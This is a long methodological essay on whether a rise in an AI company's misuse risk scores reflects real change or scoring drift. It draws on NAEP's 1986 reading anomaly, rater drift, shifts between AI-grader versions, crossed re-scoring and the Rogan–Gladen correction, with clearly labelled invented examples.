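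When researchers don't know which items are sound, they often start with a provisional anchor, remove items that seem to have changed, and repeat until the set stops changing. A short anchor is less likely to contain a bad item but links the two scales less precisely. Different methods can also disagree about which items are sound. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which uses anchor items to compare the safety of AI models in different languages, checks its choice against two other ways of detecting differential item functioning. Their rankings of the items correlated with the original ranking at only 0.36 and 0.24. That is more agreement than chance would produce, but low enough that the choice of anchor still matters.

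*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses a safeguard that would be easy to copy. The paper tests whether rankings of AI models with nearly equal scores stay the same when the mix of questions changes. It selects low-DIF questions using models from half of the companies and applies them to models from the other half, so a company's own results don't influence which questions are used to score its models. Anthropic could likewise choose anchors using a random half of its accounts and estimate the trend from the rest.

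*CurveShift* (2026) comes closest to Anthropic's problem because it compares periods. It estimates how much better newer AI models do on hard tasks than their overall ability would predict, and treats the excess as DIF between periods. It also considers a rival explanation, that hard tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, which corresponds to a higher loading. For some tasks, it measures difficulty by how long people need to complete them. This measure doesn't depend on the models' results, and misuse scores have no equivalent.

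### The reading scores that fell in 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. Like Anthropic's data, its results are a repeated cross-section. In 1986, the reading scores of 17-year-olds appeared to have dropped sharply in two years. Haertel (2016) recalls in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that the drop was too large to be credible. The scores of 9-year-olds had also fallen, but by less, while those of 13-year-olds had risen slightly.

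Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, told the newspaper Education Week that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports two further reasons officials had for doubt. The 13-year-olds' reading scores and the results in other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar decline. NAEP delayed its report and looked for a cause. It considered the sampling, the statistics, the types of questions and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, but found no answer.

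The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran NAEP, changed the test considerably between 1984 and 1986. *The 1986 NAEP Design*, which ETS wrote in advance, lists a new definition of the age groups, a single testing period in spring instead of three during the school year, and more emphasis on higher-order thinking. ETS expected these changes to make it hard to link the results to past data. Questions reused from 1984 also appeared in different places in the booklets, next to different questions.

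Moving a question within a test can make it harder. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* cites a study by Albano of more than 93,000 pupils, which found that questions were 8% harder in the middle of a first-grade reading test than at the beginning. The effect varied from question to question, so testers can't remove it by adding the same correction to every score.

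Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control in their technical report, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*. They could not rule out the design changes, and concluded that nobody could estimate their effect from the existing data. The 1984 pupils had taken only the old version and the 1986 pupils only the new one, so any difference between the versions could not be separated from any difference between the pupils.

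The Education Department meanwhile appointed a panel of 15 experts under Edward Haertel of Stanford University. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that most of the panel blamed the test's design and administration. Pupils had taken it 22 days earlier than in 1984 and answered more background questions. The gap between weak and strong readers had also widened, and the panel thought the changes might have hurt weaker pupils most.

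The panel also doubted the 1984 figures. Stricter graduation requirements might have caused more weak pupils to drop out for a while, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds who remained. So part of the later fall may have come from a change in who was at school.

Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, disagreed and argued that the decline was real. She attributed it to changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics (teaching children to sound out words), which could have harmed weaker 9-year-olds. Her explanation was consistent with the wider gap between weak and strong readers. Haertel replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain such a large decline in two years. The move away from phonics also explains the 17-year-olds' scores poorly, since they had the steepest drop but had learned to read about a decade earlier.

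Settling the dispute required new data, so in 1988 NAEP ran what testers call a bridge study, giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of pupils. In an invented example, if comparable groups averaged 290 on the old version and 283 on the new one, the 7-point gap would have to come from the difference between the versions, apart from sampling error. If scores had fallen by 10 points between 1984 and 1986, about 3 points of that fall would be real.

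Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the experiment in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Rothman (1990) summarised the results in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reporting that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The steep drop was therefore mostly an artefact, probably because pupils met the old questions in a new context. Chall was right that there had been some decline, but the quick recovery is hard to reconcile with a lasting effect of worse teaching. For 13-year-olds, the correction turned a rise in raw scores into a slight decline.

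Zwick and colleagues conceded that the 1986 results were "not fully understood", and NAEP again left them out of its published trend. The researchers concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure", and recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-term trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive tests.

NAEP officials investigated the 1986 results because the drop was too large to believe and contradicted everything else they knew. They might have reported a change of a few points in the direction they expected without investigating it. In 2025 most people expected AI misuse risk to rise, so Anthropic's figure would not prompt the same scrutiny even if much of the rise came from the scoring.

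NAEP later kept a long-term test that stayed nearly the same, while its main test could change as teaching did. When it had to update the long-term test in 2004, it ran another bridge study. According to NAEP, about 14,000 pupils per subject took the old version, while 24,000 took the new reading test and 22,000 the new mathematics test. Results on the two versions were only a few points apart, and NAEP could continue the trend. A company could similarly keep one score fixed to measure trends and improve another to decide which accounts to investigate.

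Education still has this problem. The international PISA test moved from paper to computers in 2015, and Germany's mathematics score fell from 514 to 506. *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* recalculates the change in several ways. With all the questions and no adjustment for the switch to computers, the fall is 12 to 16 points. With only the questions that the test's organisers judged to work the same way on paper and on screen, it is 1 to 9 points. When the paper adjusts for the switch using data from a German field test, the estimates become rises of 1 and 2 points. The standard errors are about 5 to 8 points, so the true change is uncertain on any method. But the pupils' answers were the same throughout, so the 18-point range between the estimates comes from how the analysts linked the tests.

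### When the score is a recipe

One objection to applying factor models to ARiES is that a risk index may not reflect a hidden trait. In a reflective measure, the trait causes the indicators, as a fever causes both a high thermometer reading and a hot forehead. In a formative measure, the indicators make up the thing being measured. For example, researchers often calculate socioeconomic status from income, education and occupation. A pay rise increases someone's score without giving them another degree, so the indicators don't have to move together.

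ARiES looks largely formative, since Guru and colleagues designed it to stay meaningful when one of its parts is missing. The weak correlation of 0.28 between technical sophistication and the rest of the score also suggests this, since the two share only about 8% of their variation. If no common trait causes the three parts, a factor model can fail even though Anthropic scored both halves identically, and a good fit would be hard to interpret.

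The objection is strong against a factor analysis of the three parts, but a formative score must still be comparable across the two periods. Some of its ingredients are also reflective. Claude's grading of technical sophistication, for example, covers four qualities that all plausibly reflect how skilled the attacker is. If Anthropic recorded a separate grade for each quality, it could test their invariance properly, because four indicators are enough to check the factor model itself. However, Claude might form a general impression of an attacker and give similar grades on all four, and the grades would then fit the model well because of that impression rather than the attacker's skill.

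A company can make the whole score comparable between periods by keeping its components, their weights and the way each is measured the same, much as statistical offices measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each month. For ARiES, this includes scoring vulnerability as though every attacker had used the same version of Claude. The resulting score would leave out any extra danger from stronger models, which the company could report separately.

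Freezing a score's ingredients has limits, because an unchanged ingredient can come to mean something else. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, describes a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had learned more science. Interface points could change meaning in the same way. Using an AI agent to write malware may have indicated a committed attacker when few people used such tools, but it does little to identify one now that most of the banned accounts use them. NAEP checked its questions for this problem. Haertel notes that in 1994 NAEP treated 3 of its 195 long-term reading questions as new because they seemed to be working differently.

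A company can also check whether the same score corresponds to the same amount of real harm in both periods. For instance, if 20% of accounts scoring around 50 had a confirmed victim in the early half and only 10% did in the late half, a score of 50 would seem to have become easier to get. The check works for both formative and reflective scores, but only if the evidence of harm isn't used to calculate the score. Guru and colleagues found that attackers who used AI to move from machine to machine inside a network scored 10.5 points higher on average than those who did not. That difference can't serve as an outside check, because such techniques carry some of the highest weights in Anthropic's scoring.

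Even with invariant scoring, the average harm at a given score won't be exactly the same in both periods if attackers have become more dangerous. Suppose that 80% of the variation in scores comes from real differences in danger and the rest is noise. An account that scores 50 is more likely to have gained some of its points from noise if most accounts score lower. If the average score rises by 5.8 points and the rise is entirely real, late accounts will be about 1.2 points more dangerous on average than early accounts with the same score. If the rise is entirely inflation, they will be about 4.6 points less dangerous. So if late accounts have clearly fewer victims than early accounts with the same score, inflation is the more likely explanation, provided that investigators looked equally hard for victims in both periods.

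## Graders who become stricter or more lenient

Someone who marks 500 essays in two weeks may grade the last one more strictly or more leniently than the first. Experience, tiredness and the quality of the other essays can all shift their standard. Educational testers call this rater drift, a change over time in the scores a grader would give the same work. In misuse scoring, the graders include human investigators, safety classifiers and AI models, and rater drift in any of them can cause scoring drift in the total.

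### Severity, discrimination and use of the scale

A grader's severity drifts when they score every case higher or lower than before. A more severe grader of misuse assigns higher risk, so growing severity raises the share of cases rated medium or higher. A grader's discrimination, which is how strongly their scores respond to real differences between cases, can change too. An investigator who learns to recognise sophisticated malware will score skilled attackers higher and amateurs lower, perhaps without changing the average. Graders can also change how they use the scale, for example by starting to avoid the lowest and highest categories.

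*Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) describes statistics for detecting changes in a grader's accuracy and use of score categories. It applies them to graders of the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American pupils take for university credit.

Changes in the grader's severity matter most for Anthropic's comparison, because the cut-off seems to lie close to the average score. Better discrimination moves accounts' scores away from the average in both directions, so it changes the share rated medium or higher much less. The effect of scale use depends on the category, since a grader who stops using "critical" doesn't change that share, but one who becomes reluctant to use "low" can raise it a lot.

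### The many-facet Rasch model

To separate graders from the work they grade, testers often use the many-facet Rasch model. A facet is anything that affects the score, such as the pupil, the question or the grader. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting Differential Rater Functioning over Time (DRIFT)*, used a model of this family for graders who change. Adapted to accounts that graders sort into risk tiers, with a severity that can differ from one period to the next, it is

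$$\ln\frac{P_{njt}(k)}{P_{njt}(k-1)} = \theta_n + s_{jt} - \tau_k.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that grader $j$ in period $t$ puts account $n$ in tier $k$ rather than the tier below. On the right, $\theta_n$ is how dangerous the account is, $s_{jt}$ is the grader's severity in that period, and $\tau_k$ is the level an account needs to reach tier $k$. In the usual version for exams, severity has a minus sign because a severe marker lowers the score.

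If an account lies half a unit below the medium tier ($\theta_n - \tau_k = -0.5$) and the tiers above medium are ignored, a grader with a severity of 0 has a 38% chance of rating it medium (odds of $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$). If the grader's severity rises to 0.5, the chance rises to 50%. To allow for the other kinds of drift, analysts can multiply $\theta_n$ by a slope that varies by grader and period (discrimination), or let each grader have their own $\tau_k$ in each period (scale use).

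Only the sum $\theta_n + s_{jt}$ affects the ratings, so danger and severity cannot be told apart unless something links the two periods, just like ability and difficulty in a school test. If each period's graders see only that period's accounts, we can add 0.5 units to the danger of every late account and subtract 0.5 units from the severity of every late grader without changing any predicted rating. Collecting more accounts doesn't help, because the new ratings would fit both sets of values equally well.

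The best way to link the two periods is to have graders from both score the same set of cases. An old account's record doesn't change, so $\theta_n$ is the same both times and any systematic difference in the ratings comes from the graders. Graders who work in both periods can also link them, but only if the analyst assumes that some of those graders kept the same standard. That assumption is risky for people, but much safer for an AI grader if the company keeps the model version, prompt and settings exactly the same.

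### How much human graders drift

Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, estimated real change and rater drift together, using observers' scores of lessons by 458 middle-school teachers over about two years. The trends in teaching quality were small, but the observers' severity shifted a great deal in their first days of scoring and kept shifting for nearly two years. Their standards also grew further apart over time.

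Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019) found much less cause for concern in *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program*, which analysed three consecutive administrations, from 2016 to 2018, of a school test used in several American states. They measured severity by comparing the graders' scores with experts' scores for the same benchmark answers. Scoring in mathematics was relatively stable. In English, graders became slightly stricter on short answers. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

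Palermo and his co-authors found that the cumulative effect of this on pupils' results was less than one point, on tests whose scales span 432 to 582 points, according to *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), a summary from their employer, Measurement Incorporated.

The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. A pupil's test result can combine many answers, and drift towards strictness on one answer may cancel drift towards leniency on another. Errors have less chance to cancel in an observer's score for a lesson. The misuse risk score is probably more like the lesson score, at least in the part that Claude grades. If one version of Claude grades the technical sophistication of every account, a change in its standard affects all the grades at once.

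Individual graders can drift without producing an overall trend. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay graders in five successive periods of marking and found that the graders drifted towards the mean. The average can stay the same if strict graders become more lenient while lenient ones become stricter. Hoskens and Wilson also gave the graders' leaders feedback during the marking, but the planned comparison with a control condition failed, which they attributed to contamination. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether feedback prevents drift.

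### Scoring old cases again

Testing organisations check for drift by trend scoring, in which current graders rescore a sample of answers from an earlier test and analysts compare the new scores with the old ones. A company can do the same with anchor cases, a fixed set of old accounts that it rescores each period.

NAEP, the American school assessment whose reading scores fell implausibly in 1986, routinely has graders re-score answers from earlier years. NCES, the government agency that runs it, first measures how often two graders agree within one year. When graders re-score old answers in a later year, their agreement with the old scores should be within 8 percentage points of that rate for questions worth two or three points, and within 10 for questions worth four to six. NAEP reported no such comparison with earlier years when it changed its scoring procedures for the arts in 2008.

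Agreement is a limited measure of drift because it doesn't show whether graders have become stricter or more lenient. Suppose a company rates accounts as either low or medium, and agreement with the old ratings is 8 points lower than the graders' normal agreement with each other. If all the extra disagreements are accounts that went from low to medium, the medium-or-higher share has risen by 8 points. If they are evenly divided between the two directions, the share hasn't changed.

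The choice of old cases to rescore can also mislead. In an invented example, a company rated 134 of 400 accounts (33.5%) from the first half of a year as medium or higher. Its scorer has not changed but is slightly inconsistent, so a second scoring rates 20% of the medium-or-higher accounts as low and 10% of the low accounts as medium. About 27 accounts move in each direction, and the share stays at 33.5%.

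Now the company draws a balanced sample for its check, with 100 medium-or-higher accounts and 100 low ones. The second scoring yields 80 medium-or-higher ratings from the first group and 10 from the second. The share in the sample falls from 50% to 45%, and the scorer seems to have become more lenient although nothing has changed. The sample contains too many accounts that could only move down. Reweighting corrects this by giving each group its true proportion among the 400 accounts:

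$$0.335 \times 80\% + 0.665 \times 10\% \approx 33.5\%.$$

The agreement rate also changes, from 85% in the balanced sample to 87% after reweighting.

Testers commonly fix in advance how many papers to re-score at each original score, then analyse those papers as though they had drawn them at random. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that this mistake can seriously distort both the agreement rate and the usual t-test for a change in the average score. Reweighting gives the statistics the right expected values but doesn't guarantee that they vary from sample to sample in the usual way, so a significance test can still give wrong results after the correction.

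Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an extreme example in which a paper's second score is equally likely to be 1 or 2, whatever its first score was. If 90% of the sampled papers originally scored 2, the average drops from 1.9 to 1.5. If 80% originally scored 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5. Both changes are highly significant on a standard t-test, though the second scores were assigned in the same way in both cases.

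Their solution requires a sample of papers that two graders scored on the first occasion. For papers that the first grader gave a 2, for instance, the analyst compares the second grader's scores with the new scores. Both sets of scores tend to move back towards the average by the same amount, so the difference between them is drift. In a large simulation, only this kind of analysis was effective. Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same issues arise when one automated scoring system replaces another.

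A company could easily make the sampling mistake when it rescores old misuse cases, because the ones it remembers and keeps are likely to be the serious ones. Some of those got their high scores partly by chance and will score lower the second time, which would hide the change if the grader had become stricter.

### How AI graders change between versions

An AI grader can change more abruptly than a human one. A company can replace the model, edit its prompt or rewrite the rubric (the written scoring rules) overnight, affecting every later score. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou showed that OpenAI's GPT-4 behaved considerably differently after a few months, though its name had stayed the same. More recent studies measure how such changes affect grading.

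In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models grade pupils' essays, including 977 Portuguese essays on the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and in every pair the average score differed between versions by more than chance could explain.

| Older and newer grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|
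| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A class whose essays hadn't changed would thus seem to have got worse by 133 points when the grader changed from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. That is 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, more than the shift of about 0.58 that would produce the whole rise in Anthropic's medium-or-higher share. Two successive Sonnet updates moved the scores in opposite directions, so we can't assume that newer graders are harsher. Even if they were, the effect on misuse scores would be hard to predict, because a stricter grader might give an attacker's malware a lower mark for sophistication and so lower the risk score.

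AI graders are usually chosen by how well their scores correlate with human scores, which doesn't reveal these differences. The correlation doesn't change when a grader adds or subtracts a constant amount from every score. All 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest and the most lenient differed by 219 points on average. Asking the same model several times and averaging the answers makes the score steadier but doesn't remove the constant error.

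Some updates seem to matter less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of models from the Chinese company MiniMax on four sets of judging tasks. Accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points between neighbouring releases, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant. But equally accurate graders may not be equally strict. One could wrongly rate 10 minor cases as serious while another wrongly rates 10 serious cases as minor, and both would make 10 mistakes.

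AI graders can also change in how they use the scale and how sharply they separate weak work from strong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three openly available models score the same research proposals with the same instructions. The newer version of Qwen was mostly just more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer version of Gemma separated weak proposals from strong ones more sharply, scoring the weak ones 0.80 standard deviations lower and the strong ones 0.43 higher.

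The newer version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each one, so a person who read a few of them would have seen nothing wrong. If an AI that grades accounts for misuse failed in this way, almost every account might be on the same side of a company's cut-off.

These failures need different remedies. If only the grader's severity has changed, a company can estimate the shift from anchor cases and correct for it. If the grader also ranks the cases in a different order, no formula applied to the old scores will reproduce the new ones, and the company has to score the old cases again. A grader that gives nearly everything the same score isn't worth correcting. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls to the model to find out which situation applies before the new grader scores anything important.

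Changing a grader's prompt can shift its scores more than changing the model. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), switching the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most scores for chatbot answers and text summaries by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Li kept the original model but gave it a stricter prompt, with instructions such as "reserve 4 for flawless work", scores for the summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23, depending on the criterion.

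By a rough calculation, a change of that size could raise the share of ARiES scores that are medium or higher from 33.5% to about 41%, an increase roughly a third as large as the published one. This assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 10 and that the four ingredients of the 35-point threat part count equally. Claude's grade for technical sophistication is then worth 8.75 points, so an upward shift of 0.23 of its range adds about 2 points to the total. A changed prompt for this one grade probably couldn't explain the whole rise, but classifiers and investigators may have drifted as well.

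### Changes in what the grader reads

Even a grader with a fixed standard can score the same attack differently when the description of it changes. Suppose a company works from written summaries of each account, as Guru and colleagues did, and improves its summary-writing tool at midyear. Before the change, a summary describes an attacker's request for a program to steal passwords. After the change, the summary of an identical attack also includes that the program hides from antivirus software and sends the passwords to a remote server. The grader will probably give the later account a higher score.

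The summary tool is part of the scorer, so a change to it is scoring drift. But a company that regraded its stored summaries with the new grader would miss this drift, because the early summaries would still be thin. To detect it, the company has to rewrite the early summaries from the raw prompts and tool use with the new summary tool.

The raw records can also become more detailed, for instance when the company starts to log the output of the attacker's tools. Graders would still give the same record the same score in both halves, but late attackers would look worse because the company knows more about them. To check for this, the company could remove from the late records everything it did not log in the early half, and score them again.

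Guru and colleagues report that the median account in Anthropic's data used 16 techniques in both halves, which is evidence against a large change of either sort. If the later summaries had been much more thorough, the number of techniques would probably have gone up. The summaries could still have become more detailed about intent or victims, which also affect the score.

Irrelevant extra text may sway an AI grader. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to the answers their models were judging. The resulting bias measured 0.547 for the smallest model and still about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Zhang and Yang tested whether giving two versions of a grader the same facts about each proposal would make them agree. The facts barely narrowed the gap between the versions, and packets of irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much, so the format seemed to matter more than the content.

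An unchanged grader can also become less accurate because the cases have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift", a confusing term because the judge stays the same. For example, a classifier that a company built for chat conversations might misread the long logs of a coding agent. If attackers moved from chat to coding agents during the year, the classifier's errors would change even though its code had not. Re-scoring early cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because the classifier would still handle those well. To detect it, the company would need reliable human judgements of cases from both halves of the year.

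### Crossed re-scoring

A company can measure scoring drift most directly by crossed re-scoring, in which the early and late scorers each score the cases from both halves of the year. The invented company from the sampling example has another 400 accounts from the late half, and at midyear it replaced its AI grader and retrained a classifier. Its published figures rose 22.5 points, from 33.5% for early cases under the early scorer to 56.0% for late cases under the late scorer. Crossed re-scoring adds the percentages for early cases under the late scorer and late cases under the early scorer.

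| | Early scorer | Late scorer | Difference between scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cases | 33.5% (134) | 42.5% (170) | 9.0 points |
| Late cases | 48.0% (192) | 56.0% (224) | 8.0 points |
| Difference between cases | 14.5 points | 13.5 points | |

Reading across a row, the cases are the same and only the scorer differs, so the difference is scoring drift. Reading down a column, the scorer is the same and only the cases differ. The company can therefore split the rise in two ways:

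$$22.5 = \underbrace{9.0}_{\text{drift on early cases}} + \underbrace{13.5}_{\text{change under the late scorer}}$$

$$22.5 = \underbrace{14.5}_{\text{change under the early scorer}} + \underbrace{8.0}_{\text{drift on late cases}}$$

Drift is 9.0 points on one set of cases and 8.0 on the other because, in this dataset, slightly fewer late accounts lie just below the cut-off between low and medium. A stricter scorer changes the share rated medium or higher only by moving accounts across that cut-off, and both scorers put accounts far from it on the same side. The same increase in strictness therefore moves fewer late accounts. The two figures would also differ if the late scorer were stricter on some kinds of attack than on others, and the late half contained fewer of those attacks.

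With 400 accounts per half, a gap of one point could also be chance. Suppose the late scorer moves 60 early accounts up across the line and 24 down, a net gain of 36 accounts, or 9.0 points. The 95% margin of error on that gain is about 4 points. If the late accounts shift in a similar way, the margin on the difference between 9.0 and 8.0 is about 6 points.

In practice, drift can depend much more strongly on which cases are graded. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the new grader was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on 48 anchor proposals but 0.73 stricter on a larger pool. For Gemma, the shift was larger on the anchors (0.30) than on the pool (0.11). Zhang and Yang had built some of the anchors to be clearly sound or clearly flawed. A company that chooses clear examples as its anchor cases could misjudge drift among the ambiguous accounts near the cut-off, which matter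 most for the share.

After the company removes the drift measured on early cases, 13.5 points of the rise remain, from 42.5% to 56.0% under the late scorer. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Judged by the same standard, the late accounts look more dangerous than the early ones. The attackers may have become more dangerous, the company may be facing or catching a different mix of them, or its records may have become more complete.

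The late scorer might recognise serious cases that the early scorer missed, or it might exaggerate minor ones. The table shows how far the scorers disagree, but telling which is right requires each scorer's sensitivity (the share of serious cases it correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of minor cases it correctly identifies).

### What a company has to keep

For the first of the two splits, the company needs only the early cases and its current scorer. It can get the table's other new figure, 48.0%, only if the early scorer still works. That figure gives a second estimate of the drift and shows whether the size of the drift depends heavily on which cases the company uses.

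To run an old AI grader, the company needs the exact model version, the prompt, the rubric, the settings and the code that turns the model's answer into a number. It has to store these as a set, because a prompt that works with one version can fail with another. Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt for the Mistral model that gave nearly every proposal the same score. Its scores spread out somewhat, but the same rewording made no difference to the older version. The company also needs its old classifiers and the formula that combines everything.

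Old models don't always remain available. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4, so it never graded the English essays. A company that grades with its own models can avoid this problem, but one that uses another provider's models should run the crossed comparison before the old version is withdrawn.

Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic has expanded its classifiers to catch techniques that go with high ARiES scores. Classifier scores feed into the impact part of the score, so in a follow-up study, accounts from the following year could score higher than the original 832 for the same behaviour unless Anthropic runs the same classifiers, old or new, on both sets.

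Human standards are harder to preserve because an investigator who worked in the first half of the period can't go back to judging as they did then. The best a company can do is have current investigators grade early cases. It should hide the dates and original scores, and mix the old cases with new ones. It should also leave out famous cases, which investigators would recognise.

The company must also keep the raw records, because the summaries alone can't show whether the way it writes them has changed. This may conflict with privacy rules, since the records contain users' messages and sometimes data stolen from victims. If the company can keep only some of the records, it should choose which ones at random when it first scores the records, and note each account's chance of selection so that it can reweight the results later.

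A few hundred anchor cases may be enough to detect drift. In Sunkavalli's data, re-scoring 20 essays usually revealed four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest took about 100. Those tests compared full scores, which contain more information than tiers. In the invented dataset, an estimate of the 9.0-point drift from a random sample of 100 early accounts would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so a company that looked only at the medium-or-higher share could easily miss the drift.

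A company that checks its anchors continuously also has to avoid false alarms. Li simulated the common practice of running an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score, and it gave a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because each test adds a small chance of error. Li's alternative accumulates evidence while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm below a set limit, however often the company checks. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring for every five new items, it detected the switch between Gemini models in all 60 runs on chatbot answers. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 items, it did so in only 4.

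## Estimating a trend with an imperfect classifier

To learn which of two scorers is closer to the truth, a company needs someone to grade a sample of accounts more carefully than either scorer does. Suppose experts do this by reading each account's full record. We call an account serious if they would rate it medium or higher, and minor otherwise. The true share is the percentage of accounts that are serious. Experts make mistakes too, but for now we treat their verdicts as the truth.

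### How a scorer's errors can create a trend

A scorer's sensitivity here is the proportion of serious accounts that it rates medium or higher, and its specificity is the proportion of minor accounts that it rates low. In a new invented example about a different company, each half of the year has 1,000 accounts, of which 400 are serious, so the true share stays at 40%. At midyear the company switches to a scorer that is more likely to rate accounts medium or higher.

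| | Early scorer | Late scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.875 | 0.665 |
| Serious accounts rated medium or higher | 260 of 400 | 360 of 400 |
| Minor accounts rated medium or higher | 75 of 600 | 201 of 600 |
| Observed share | 33.5% | 56.1% |

The observed share rises exactly as much as Anthropic's did, although the attackers have not changed. The late scorer finds 100 more serious accounts than the early one and raises 126 more false alarms.

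Overall accuracy barely changes, since the early scorer classifies 785 of the 1,000 accounts correctly and the late one 759. But the early scorer mostly misses serious accounts (140 misses, 75 false alarms), while the late scorer mostly raises false alarms (201 false alarms, 40 misses). The early scorer therefore understates the share of serious accounts by 6.5 points, and the late one overstates it by 16.1. Together, these errors account for the entire apparent rise of 22.6 points.

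*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives the general rule that the error in a measured difference equals the change in the scorer's net error. Crayton tested this on a scorer that checks whether AI models make unsupported claims about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. The scorer did well overall, with an F1 (a summary of accuracy) of 0.916 out of 1, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on how the user had phrased the message. These rates are rough because each phrasing had only 48 answers.

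Crayton then compared two follow-up messages on 300 matched cases. One expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, and the other neutrally asked it to reconsider. Based on the scorer's labels, the rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher after the message expressing confidence. The reference grader's labels showed an increase of 2.3 points, which could be chance. Because the reference grader was another AI model, the study shows that the two graders give different effect sizes but doesn't establish which is right.

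### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a company knows its scorer's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the observed share to the true one. The observed share consists of the serious accounts that the scorer catches and the minor ones that it wrongly flags:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true}).$$

Solving for the true share gives

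$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the invented example it recovers the truth in both halves:

$$\frac{0.335 + 0.875 - 1}{0.65 + 0.875 - 1} = \frac{0.210}{0.525} = 0.40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.561 + 0.665 - 1}{0.90 + 0.665 - 1} = \frac{0.226}{0.565} = 0.40.$$

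The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that guesses. If the scorer's error rates stay the same, the observed change is J times the true change. With the early scorer in use all year, a real rise of 20 points would look like a rise of 10.5. Constant error rates therefore understate a real rise, and the measured rate can rise without a real increase only if the error rates change.

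*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. It shows that the raw share is too high when the true share is low and too low when the true share is high. Misses and false alarms cancel at one true share in between, which is about 26% for the early scorer in the example and 77% for the late one. At a true share of 40%, the early scorer's raw share is therefore too low and the late scorer's is too high.

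*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of which of 65,704 pairs of items from scientific reviews are similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The paper warns that the correction assumes these rates hold across the full set. That assumption is easier to defend for one model judging one collection than for a company's scorer over a year in which models, classifiers and attackers all change.

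### Error rates from the wrong period

Suppose the company in the example measured its scorer's error rates carefully in the early half and saw no need to do it again. Correcting the late figure with the early rates gives

$$\frac{0.561 + 0.875 - 1}{0.525} \approx 0.83.$$

After the correction, the company would report that the share of serious accounts had risen from 40% to 83%. This overstates the rise by 43 points, compared with 22.6 points without the correction.

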